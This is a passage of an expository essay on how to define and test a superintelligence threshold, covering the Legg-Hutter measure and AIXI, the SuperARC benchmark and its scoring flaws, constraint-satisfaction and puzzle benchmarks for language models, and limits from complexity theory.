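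The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier. It starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, and uses the weight 2^(−K) as each environment's initial probability. After each observation, it discards the environments that the observation rules out and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. It then works out the consequences of every possible course of action in all the remaining environments and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

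AIXI has the best average score, but it may not win in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who puts twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive, but this rightly counts for little in the score, because environments with such a twist are more complex than those without it.

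DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, on which both Legg and Hutter worked, uses this theory as background for its definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat the Legg-Hutter score as a continuous scale with AIXI at the top and ASI somewhere below it. They don't name a score at which ASI begins, and they say they aren't using the measure literally. Setting a threshold would require a specific score, and nobody knows even where people would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

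Unlike a finished AI model, AIXI also begins with no experience and learns as it goes, so Genewein and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with a model's design and training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, a tester would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is sure to do better only if the set of tasks is broad enough.

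### Why nobody can compute it

Proving that a string has a complexity of 21 bits requires showing that no program of 20 bits or fewer prints it. Of the roughly one million 20-bit programs, some stop quickly and others are still running after a year. No general method can determine which of those will eventually stop, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Any program that prints the string sets an upper limit on its complexity, but a shorter one may always be found later.

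AIXI uses K in its starting probabilities, so nobody can compute AIXI either. Even if K were known, planning would be practically impossible, because AIXI has to evaluate every possible future in every possible environment. Programs that approximate AIXI exist, and they improve with more computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily.

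Legg and Hutter distinguished between a definition and a test, and compared their score to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but in practice they check for a long list of particular patterns. Similarly, a tester could generate random programs, use each one as an environment, and average the agent's results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the score into a practical test. Such a test gives an estimate, so the usual cautions about sampling apply.

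Legg and Hutter also deliberately left limits on computing resources out of the score. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. This is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but a threshold needs a resource limit because the same model may pass with a year of computing time and fail with an hour.

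### The reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one command in a language designed for statistics might take a page in another. In the theory, the "language" is a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine affects the score, as a case with only two environments and two agents shows. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, and Agent B does the reverse.

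| Reference machine | K of first environment | K of second environment | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 2 bits | 5 bits | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 |
| Machine 2 | 5 bits | 2 bits | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |

Agent A scores eight times as high as agent B on Machine 1 but only one-eighth as high on Machine 2, even though neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how much the complexity K can differ between two machines. Either machine can run the other's programs using a translator, so K changes by no more than the translator's length. For a file with a complexity of a million bits, a translator of 100 bits makes almost no difference. But the Legg-Hutter score uses K as an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of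 agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the tester chose among simple machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how badly the choice of reference machine can distort scores. In one environment they construct, one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to none. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and shares the remaining 0.001 among all the others. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. By choosing which action leads to the reward, a tester can put even AIXI in the bottom group. A similar construction gives an agent that does nothing almost the highest possible score.

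Another of their constructions changes the weights inside AIXI but not the test. Suppose AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as the policy brings in a little reward, AIXI sticks to it and so never discovers that this belief is false. If the policy is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

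A test without weights could require that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter proved that every agent passes this test. For any agent, however stupid, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes any rival that acts differently.

Leike and Hutter describe the Legg-Hutter score as entirely subjective, but they call their own machines unnatural, so their result does not show that ordinary choices of machine produce absurd rankings. But nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural machines. One attempt looked for the machines that other machines can most easily simulate, on average, and failed because the average it needed does not exist. Another option is to require a short translator to some standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard. An author who wants to use the score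 can still fix a simple machine before anyone knows which systems it favours. Evaluators would then be estimating the same quantity, though the threshold would depend on a human decision that the theory can't justify.

The choice of universal Turing machine matters less when a system only predicts than when it also acts. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike explains that changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors when the task is to predict a sequence that follows a computable rule. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guesses, so it always gets the evidence to correct a bad starting assumption, whereas an agent that acts may never see what its other options would have led to.

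### SuperARC, a practical test

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) presents a test for superintelligence in which the system takes no actions. It gets a sequence of digits and has to find the rule that generates them. Hector Zenil of King's College London, who led the team, defines superintelligence in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) as a flawless ability to pick out the key features of data and predict whatever can be predicted.

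The test treats compression as a sign of understanding. Someone who can shorten a thousand digits to "write 01 five hundred times" has found the pattern and can continue it. Zenil sees the history of science in the same way. Astronomers collected long lists of planets' positions, and physicists replaced the lists with short laws that also predicted future positions.

The researchers set several tasks:

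- **Predicting digits.** Three models that specialise in forecasting saw the start of a sequence and had to continue it. On binary sequences with a simple structure, the best of them, Lag-Llama, was right 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached the 50% that guessing would achieve.
- **Writing a formula or program.** Language models had to produce anything that would generate a given sequence of whole numbers. Accuracy fell as the sequences became more complex.
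- **Writing code in seven languages.** ChatGPT wrote programs in languages from Python to ArnoldC, a joke language made of film quotations. Most of the correct programs simply printed the sequence.

For the headline ranking, each language model had to find formulas for 100 short binary sequences.

To score the answers, the researchers estimate the complexity of short strings with the coding theorem method (CTM). They run a huge number of tiny programs and count how often each string comes out. A string with a short description comes out often, because many programs produce it. The method converts each string's frequency P into a complexity of −log₂ P, so a string that makes up one eighth of the output gets 3 bits, and one that makes up 1/1,024 gets 10. The halting problem is avoidable here because mathematicians know the longest time that programs this small can run before stopping, so any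 program that runs longer will never stop.

The block decomposition method (BDM) extends CTM to longer strings. It cuts a string into blocks and sums the CTM values of the distinct blocks, adding for each one the base-2 logarithm of the number of times it occurs. Suppose a string consists of three blocks, each with a CTM value of 10 bits. If the blocks are all different, the total is 30 bits. If they are identical, the total is 10 + log₂ 3, or about 11.6 bits, because a program can produce the block once and repeat it.

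Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that BDM's result depends on block size and that the method can miss patterns that span more than one block. On long strings, BDM behaves like an ordinary statistical measure. A short program can print a million binary digits of π, but the digits look like coin tosses when cut into short blocks, so BDM would give them about the same complexity as a million coin tosses.

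### How the models scored

The score sorts answers into four groups. The best answers are correct formulas that capture some structure. Next come "ordinal" answers, which are correct but only list the positions of the 1s. Below them are answers that copy out the sequence, and last are wrong answers. The formula is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of structural, ordinal and copied answers. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much simpler the answers are than the sequences. Wrong answers add nothing. Six models copied every sequence. Their δ₃ was 0.71 or 0.76, so they scored 0.007 or 0.008. The target is a score of 1, which the researchers assign to AIXI and to their own CTM/BDM method.

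| System | Structural | Ordinal | Copied | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI or CTM/BDM (target) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

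Of the 28 language models the researchers tested, 15 scored zero, including most of the newest. They conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that some have become worse at basic reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. In King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which accompanied an earlier version of the paper, the psychologist Gary Marcus says the results fit his view that such models are not moving towards real intelligence.

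The zeros don't support that conclusion. A copied sequence counts as correct, and ChatGPT-4o-mini copied all 100. ChatGPT-5.2, a much stronger model, could certainly have copied a short string of digits too. More likely, the newer models tried real formulas and got them wrong, or the procedure for reading their answers failed. Either way, the fall from 0.042 to zero is not a loss of insight, because ChatGPT-4.5 scored 0.042 by listing the positions of the 1s. Only Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout gave any structural answers.

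The ranking of the top systems also depends on the penalties of 10 and 100, which the researchers chose. If an ordinal answer were worth a twentieth of a structural one instead of a tenth, ChatGPT-4.5 would drop to 0.021 and Claude 3.5 would lead with 0.030, despite getting four in five answers wrong. The researchers checked that the scores are stable across different samples of sequences, but they did not vary the penalties in that check.

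### Who sets the target

The perfect score in the top row did not come from a test. Nobody can run AIXI, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that CTM/BDM "would achieve" perfect scores and excels "by design". They use the same method to estimate the complexity of the sequences, to grade the answers and as the ideal. In defence of this, they say that their baseline searches for actual programs and doesn't rely on BDM's estimates. They also measured the models' formulas with ordinary file compression and found the same trend towards longer answers for harder sequences. This is decent evidence that the models found little structure, but it doesn't support 1.000 as the right target.

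The target is impossible for some sequences. If a sequence has no pattern, the shortest program for it is one that prints it verbatim, and that answer can earn no more than 0.01. Many short sequences have the same limit, because even a simple rule can take more space to write down than the sequence itself.

All four authors list Oxford Immune Algorithmics as an affiliation. Zenil founded the company, which King's College London describes as applying superintelligence to healthcare. The paper declares no competing interests. Results from an independent team using its own complexity measure would add more confidence than another run by the same group.

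The choice of sequences raises a similar doubt. The researchers also tried 90 sequences of whole numbers, and the language models did much better on them. The researchers left these out of the ranking because they thought the models had probably memorised well-known sequences. That may be true, but leaving the sequences out doesn't test it. A tester could use random programs to generate new whole-number sequences, which no model could have memorised.

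*Nature Communications* accepted the paper in May 2026. The newest models in the published ranking date from late 2025, so it does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Some other experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers plan to update a public table as new models appear.

They also used the simplest possible prompt, with no examples. A model that could write and run code might search through small programs itself, much as CTM does. In the Nautilus interview, Zenil says that the AI systems that recently solved mathematical problems about 50 years old are no longer language models on their own, because developers have connected them to tools that reason with symbols. He also says he now thinks the school that relies on pattern matching and more data is "more right" than he first believed. A bare model's score is weak evidence about the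 system that people actually use, so a threshold has to specify the harness, meaning the tools and prompts used with the model.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which proposes a rival test, makes further criticisms of SuperARC. SuperARC is presented as open-ended, but the paper describes it as a fixed stock of mostly binary sequences. The paper also objects that SuperARC doesn't require each sequence to have one unquestionable continuation. Several rules that are about equally simple can fit a short binary sequence, so it may have no obvious continuation, whereas 10 is the obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 even though another rule gives 58. Finally, the paper calls it unsurprising that models asked for the pattern behind such sequences mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence". The rival test uses language models as its reference, so an author who adopted it would have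 to specify which model, as with the reference machine.

A larger problem is that a system could excel at the test while lacking common sense, social intelligence and goal-directed behaviour, as Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede. The Legg-Hutter score at least requires an agent to act and earn rewards. If a score near 1 on SuperARC were enough for superintelligence, CTM/BDM, a table of tiny programs with a rule for joining them, would already be superintelligent, but by the standards of the first section it is a savant. Zenil also says that a superintelligence would have to be superhuman, but the ranking includes no human scores.

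The underlying idea is still useful because a computer can check the answers without human judgment. It can run the program a system proposes, check its output and measure its length. A tester could make better use of this by starting from a known answer. Suppose a random 60-bit program generates a thousand binary digits, and the system sees the first 500. If the system returns a 75-bit program that reproduces those 500 and correctly predicts the rest, it has found the rule, using only 15 bits more than the original. A 500-bit copy of the digits would show no such discovery. The tester knows the target is achievable because a 60-bit answer exists, and can usually make the search harder by starting with a longer program.

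### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the goal of competence at everything. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem, and argue that a system with finite energy does better if it concentrates on a finite set of tasks. If the system spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each falls to zero. Training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at each. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that has to fold proteins and also fold laundry to do worse at either task than a specialist.

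The theorem is a weaker objection to the Legg-Hutter score than it looks. It applies when all problems count equally, and Legg and Hutter designed their weights to make problems count unequally. AIXI also shows that a system can score high without succeeding at every task. The argument from finite resources is stronger. A real system can be good at only some tasks, and a score that gives almost all its weight to very short programs rewards it for being good at tasks that nobody needs done.

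The Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence of Goldfeder and colleagues avoids the problem by scoring how fast a system learns, so a tester needs only a sample of tasks that are new to the system. But the measured speed depends on the pass mark the tester chooses. Suppose two systems learn to read a new kind of medical scan. The first reaches 90% accuracy after 50 labelled scans and never gets beyond 92%. The second needs 500 scans to reach 90%, and reaches 99% after 2,000. The first learns ten times as fast if the pass mark is 90%, but never passes if it is 99%.

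A measure of how efficiently a system learns also depends on the unit. A tester can count examples, hours, dollars or, in an interactive task, actions, and a system that needs few examples may need a lot of computing for each one. Earlier training also affects the result. A system that has already seen a million similar scans will seem to learn the new kind almost instantly, so the tester has to know what was in its training data or invent tasks unlike anything in it.

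Goldfeder and colleagues object to using human performance as the benchmark, yet half of their definition requires a system to exceed people, so they still have to choose which people, how many and with what tools. The other half covers useful tasks that people can't do. Because these tasks have no human performance to exceed, anyone defining a threshold must set the required level in some other way, for instance as a distance from the best possible result.

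The word "useful" excludes endless pointless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. The choice does matter for a threshold. Suppose one system quickly learns to place advertisements and another quickly learns to design malaria vaccines. The first may score higher if usefulness means revenue, because most people at risk of malaria have little money, but the second will score higher if a panel of doctors decides what is useful. Changing the definition of usefulness can therefore reverse the ranking, as changing the reference machine did in the two-machine example.

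Agreement within society needs a procedure, and someone has to decide who takes part. Agreement also works badly for tasks beyond human ability, whose value may become clear only after a machine has done them. Number theory had few practical uses until cryptographers built codes on it in the 1970s, and a panel in 1950 might well have left it off a list of valuable tasks.

A government that wants a warning of danger has a further reason to avoid the word "useful". A system that learned to design a new pathogen within a day would have exactly the kind of ability the threshold should detect. A market or panel would probably not list that task as useful, so the government would have to ask for tasks with large consequences, good or bad.

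## Problems with many interacting constraints

A school timetable, a hospital roster and a sudoku are all constraint satisfaction problems. Such a problem has variables, a list of values that each variable can take, and constraints that forbid some combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking a constraint. In the hospital roster, each nurse has one variable per day, and its value is a shift or a day off. One constraint might forbid an early shift straight after a night shift.

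These problems suit a task-class criterion because a computer can generate endless new ones and quickly check any proposed solution. The tester also needs a difficulty parameter, and the number of constraints is a poor one on its own.

### When more constraints make a problem easier

The standard example is 3-SAT, which has n variables that are each true or false, and m constraints called clauses. Each clause is a condition on three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Three variables have eight combinations of values, and each clause forbids one of them, in this case A false, B true and C false. In random 3-SAT, a computer picks each clause's three variables and forbidden combination at random.

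An assignment of values has a 7/8 chance of satisfying a random clause. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign values to n variables, so a problem with m clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 2^17.7, or 220,000, but only about half of such problems have any solution. The average is high because solutions come in large groups. A problem with a solution that leaves 20 variables free to take either value has over a million solutions. If a fifth of problems were like that, they would produce roughly the whole average, even if the rest had none.

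| Clauses, for 100 variables | Expected number of solutions | Problems with a solution | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2^61.5 | Nearly all | Easy: solutions are plentiful |
| 427 | 2^17.7 | About half | Hardest |
| 600 | 2^−15.6 | Almost none | Easier: contradictions appear early |

The computer scientists Gomes and Walsh explain that problems in the middle of the range are so hard because setting one variable leaves a slightly smaller problem much like the original, so a program finds out only deep in the search whether that choice could work. They also describe a method that predicts the switch from solvable to unsolvable where the expected number of solutions is about 1. For 3-SAT with 100 variables, this method gives 519 clauses, which is about a fifth too high. Crawford and Auton located the switch by experiment, using several million random problems. Their formula, as given in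 *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026), puts the point where half the problems are solvable at 428 clauses for 100 variables.

To make larger problems of the same kind, a tester has to know whether the hard region stays at the same ratio of clauses to variables. Methods from physics predict a ratio of about 4.267 for 3-SAT, which *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) used as a guide for testing language models. Until 2026 nobody had proved that the ratio settles at a fixed value as the number of variables grows. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, explains a proof that an internal OpenAI model found shortly after the mathematician Carenini had proved the same result. The proof covers clauses of any fixed length of at least three variables, but doesn't give the value. For 3-SAT, Vorobyev (2026), in *An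 upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, lowered the proven upper bound from 4.4898 to just above the prediction. The best proven lower bound is still 3.52.

### How the constraints connect

Two problems with the same numbers of variables and constraints can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which constraints share variables. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) showed this with problems built from networks of points and links. Each link is a variable equal to 0 or 1, and each point has a constraint that sets whether the values of its links must add up to an odd or an even number. Every link touches two points, so the total over all points is always even. Verma chose constraints that would make the total odd, so none of these problems has a solution, and a program has to prove that.

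Some of the networks were ladders, which a program can work along from one end, tracking only a few links at a time. Others were expanders, in which every group of points has many links to the rest, so there is no end to start from. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose hit a median of 117 dead ends on the ladders and 5,550 on the expanders, although the two had nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables. Random problems with more than twice that ratio were easier than either, with a median of 43.5 dead ends.

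Difficulty for a solver did not predict difficulty for language models. Verma asked three models, all now outdated, whether each problem had a solution. Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on ladders than on expanders, while Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. On another family of problems, renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100% to about 7%, though the logic was unchanged. A tester who sets the difficulty with a solver therefore has to check that the problems also get harder for the systems being tested, and should present each problem in several equivalent forms.

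### How AI systems do as problems grow

In 2025 two studies reported that language models fail once puzzles reach a certain size. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 generated logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest. OpenAI's o1 solved 97.2% of puzzles with fewer than 1,000 arrangements but 42.5% of those with at least ten billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 84.7% to 1%.

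*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks must be moved between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. As the models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

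*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to the study, argued that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, but the same short rule generates all of them, and several models of the time could write a correct program that prints the moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the study's river crossings were impossible. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but the test included larger groups. Because the test accepted only a list of moves, even a perfect solver would have scored zero on those cases.

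When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to cross, so size was a poor measure of difficulty here too. The original study was right, though, that the length of the answer did not fully explain the failures. Gemini began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time.

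Three benchmarks from 2026 avoid some of these problems, and their results depend heavily on what the models are allowed to use.

Waugh (2026) selected 300 puzzles of 20 types, including sudoku, for *Pencil Puzzle Bench*. On a set of 84 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 20.2% in a single reply, and 56.0% when it could make moves one at a time and ask a checker which rules it had broken. These step-by-step attempts cost an average of $9.74 each. Waugh found that the number of moves in a solution explained 9% of the variation in difficulty, while a measure of how far the solution could be compressed explained 39%.

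*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on generated problems from 39 families, described in ordinary language, and lets them answer that no solution exists. GPT-5.5 scored 87.6% on the easier set and 66.9% on the harder one. When it could run code and general-purpose solvers, its score on the harder set rose to 80.9%. The same tools raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score from 18.5% to 70.5%. Reducing tool use from eight rounds to four lowered some models' scores by as much as 37 points. These scores don't mark fixed levels of ability, because the harder set includes only problems that at least one leading model had failed. A program that always answered "no solution" would score 30.7%.

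The most recent of the three, *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models notice a small change that makes a problem much harder. It pairs easier problems with harder versions. For example, the easier version might be to colour the points of a network with two colours so that no linked points match, and the harder version to do the same with three. With two colours, making one point red forces its neighbours to be blue and theirs to be red, so a program never has to guess. With three, it may have to guess and backtrack. Models had to write a program that solved each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94.4% of the easier versions and 68.4% of the harder ones.

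A lack of computing time does not explain most of that gap. Giving the programs ten times as long raised the average score on the harder versions only from 28.5% to 31.9%. About a fifth of the failures came from malformed or unfinished code. The researchers checked a sample of 480 problem descriptions, found that rewriting had made 4.2% of them unfaithful to the original problem, and removed those. The unchecked descriptions probably contain a similar share of errors, so a 99% pass mark on this test would be meaningless.

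These results don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they understate what the best models can do. But in the first two benchmarks, tools and feedback often changed a model's score by more than the difference in score between two models.

A tester also has to score whole solutions. A hospital can't use a roster that satisfies 39 of 40 rules if the remaining rule requires a doctor on every ward. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 instructions at once. With eight instructions, a model that met each one about 41% of the time on average met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, a model would need to meet each instruction about 92% of the time to meet all eight half the time.

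### Solvers that nobody calls superintelligent

The main objection to a threshold based on constraint problems is that ordinary software already solves enormous ones. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions that programs have solved planning problems with millions of clauses and found the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. A program also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. These programs, like the DART planning tool, are exceptionally good at only a narrow kind of task.

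The objection applies to the new benchmarks. Waugh chose the 300 puzzles from a collection of 62,231 and had used an ordinary solver to confirm that each has exactly one solution. That solver would score 100% on the test, on which GPT-5.2 scored 56%. Any test that gets its answers from a solver can contain only problems that a solver can handle.

A tester can create problems that existing solvers can't solve by choosing a solution first and then generating constraints that it satisfies. Checking an answer remains easy, even if nobody could have found one. But careless generation can leave clues to the solution. In 3-SAT, if the tester rejects only the clauses that the hidden solution would break, seven of the eight possible versions of each clause remain. A given variable appears in the form that matches its hidden value in four of those seven. A program can therefore guess much of the solution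 by counting how often each variable appears in each form. The tester can cancel this clue by choosing among the seven versions with unequal probabilities.

If a tester only made the problems larger, a better solver would still be enough to solve them. The tester could require more by describing the problems in ordinary language, as Pati and colleagues did, because a solver needs formal notation. But developers can combine a solver with a language model, as in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), where a language model translates logic puzzles and an exact solver solves them. Using ordinary language therefore mostly tests translation, which current models do well. Longer descriptions could make translation harder, but *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) warns that added length often increases ambiguity faster than real difficulty. If two careful readers would write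 down different constraints, the problem has no correct answer.

Hiding some of the constraints is a stronger addition. A hospital manager may not mention that two nurses refuse to work together until a draft roster pairs them. A tester could imitate this by holding back some of the rules and answering yes-or-no questions about them. If 10 hidden rules come from a known list of 100, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining sets, so no method can be sure of identifying the rules in fewer than 44 questions. The tester can then compare the number of questions a system needs with this limit rather than with the number people need. A system may need fewer questions if it only has to find a roster that works, because some hidden rules may never matter.

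Constraints can also change during the test. If six nurses fall ill, the best new roster might change half the hospital's shifts, which would make it useless in practice, so the tester has to count changed shifts as well as broken rules. An ordinary solver can also revise the roster once someone has written down the new rule, so changing constraints mainly test whether a system notices the change and updates its description of the problem.

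Including many families of problems strengthens a test less than one might expect. Three-colouring, 3-SAT and the general form of many puzzles are NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and that a program can translate any other problem with quickly checkable solutions into any of these without much extra work. A single 3-SAT solver with 39 translation programs could therefore cover 39 families. Breadth tests the system only if the families are new to the developer, so that the system has to write the translations itself. The tester could keep the families secret until the developer has submitted the final version of the system.

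### What complexity theory rules out

An essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that discussions of superintelligence should rest on computational hardness, which has a precise definition. It claims that hard problems will constrain any AI, however clever, just as they constrain people. If so, that would be good news for anyone worried about superintelligence, and it would also limit what a threshold could reasonably require.

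A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Most experts believe that none exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, remains open. If they are right, no person or machine can solve every case of 3-SAT exactly in polynomial time, and a threshold that required this would be impossible to meet.

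*Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that much is still possible when a problem is NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. It also concerns exact answers, while a hospital would be happy with a roster that costs 0.5% more than the minimum. For some problems, though, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard. The theory describes how running time grows as problems get larger, which doesn't determine whether a computer can schedule 500 nurses by Friday.

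Two systems can also differ greatly in how well they solve NP-hard problems. Suppose a method needs 2ⁿ steps for n variables, and a computer can do 2⁵⁰ steps in a day, enough for 50 variables. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 10 more variables in the same time. But a method that needs 1.3ⁿ steps can handle 132 variables on the original computer, even though its running time is still exponential. People face the same limits as machines, so an AI with a better method could far outperform them without being able to solve every hard problem.

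### Measuring against the best known algorithm

Testers could compare AI with the best known algorithm instead of with people, but that standard also changes. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. Both need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, which many experts had believed was the best possible for multiplication.

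In November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough for the Fourier transform in the standard linear-circuit model, and that no method in that model can do better. For n of about a million, n log n is about 20n and n√(log n) is about 4.5n, though both figures leave out constant factors that could cancel the gain in practice. The proof sets a fixed standard for that model, as solving checkers did for that game. Neither result makes constraint problems easier, and as long as P versus NP is open, the best method for solving them could keep improving.

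As with human tools, the remedy is to name the solvers, their versions and a date. But a system tested in 2030 could then pass just by downloading a solver from 2029. To prevent this, the tester can give the system the same solvers as the baseline and no internet access, so that any advantage comes from the system itself. Its training data may still include newer ideas, so the tester should also record when that data ends.

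### A model threshold

A threshold built from these parts might read as follows. The numbers are examples that an author would have to adjust to the purpose.

| Part | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To detect a system that solves constraint problems far beyond the reach of existing software |
| Families | 20 families that independent experts write and keep secret until the developer has submitted a final version |
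| Description | Ordinary language that two experts have separately translated into the same constraints, with 10 further rules hidden in each problem |
| Size | Large enough that the best of three named solvers, given all the rules in formal notation, would need about 1,000 times the budget |
| Share solved | At least 95 of 100 new problems per family, in at least 18 families |
| Budget | 24 hours, $1,000 of computing and 100 questions about the hidden rules per problem |
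| Tools | The three named solvers and a programming language, without internet access |
| Scoring | A computer checks every constraint, and one broken rule counts as a failure |
| Who decides | A tester with no financial interest in the result |

The required increase in problem size depends on the problem family. If a solver's running time doubles with every 10 extra variables, a factor of 1,000 in running time corresponds to about 100 more variables than the solver can handle within the budget. If the time doubles with every 50, the same factor corresponds to about 500 more. A fixed increase of 100 variables would therefore require a thousandfold lead in the first family but only a fourfold lead in the second. The tester has to estimate these figures from smaller problems, because running the solver for 1,000 times the budget would take nearly three years per problem.

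Luck is unlikely to decide whether a system passes. A system with a true success rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of getting 95 out of 100 problems right in any one family, and almost no chance of doing so in 18 families. One with a rate of 98% passes more than 99% of the time, if results in different families are independent. Running a system on all 2,000 problems would cost at most $2 million in computing, far less than the $90 billion for DeepMind's hypothetical group of experts.

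This level may not be achievable, because although each problem has a hidden solution, there may be no method that finds it within a day. The tester should therefore also report the largest size at which the system solves 95% of the problems, to distinguish a system with a 200-fold lead over the solvers from one with no lead.

A system might pass by inventing a better solver during the test. If its developer then publishes that solver, anyone could combine it with an ordinary language model and perhaps pass too. The tester can prevent this by adding each published solver to the named list before the next test, but doing so changes the standard again.

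## Problems that trade several objectives against each other

A hospital roster can obey every rule and still be bad. The hospital wants it to be cheap, to share the night shifts fairly and to remain workable when somebody falls ill, but beyond a certain point, improving one of these makes another worse. Such a problem usually has no single best answer, so a tester needs another way to decide whether one system's answers are better than another's.

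### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

One solution Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A roster that costs $1,000,000 and leaves 10 shifts uncovered dominates one that costs $1,050,000 and leaves 12. The first roster doesn't dominate one that costs $950,000 and leaves 20, because that one is cheaper. The Pareto front consists of the results that no possible solution dominates. From any result on the front, improving one objective means worsening at least one other.

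Because clients may not know in advance which compromise they want, systems often return a set of solutions. The usual score for a set is its hypervolume. The tester picks a reference point r, which is a poor value for each objective, and measures the region between that point and the solutions:

HV(S, r) = volume of all points q with r ≤ q ≤ p for some solution p in the set S

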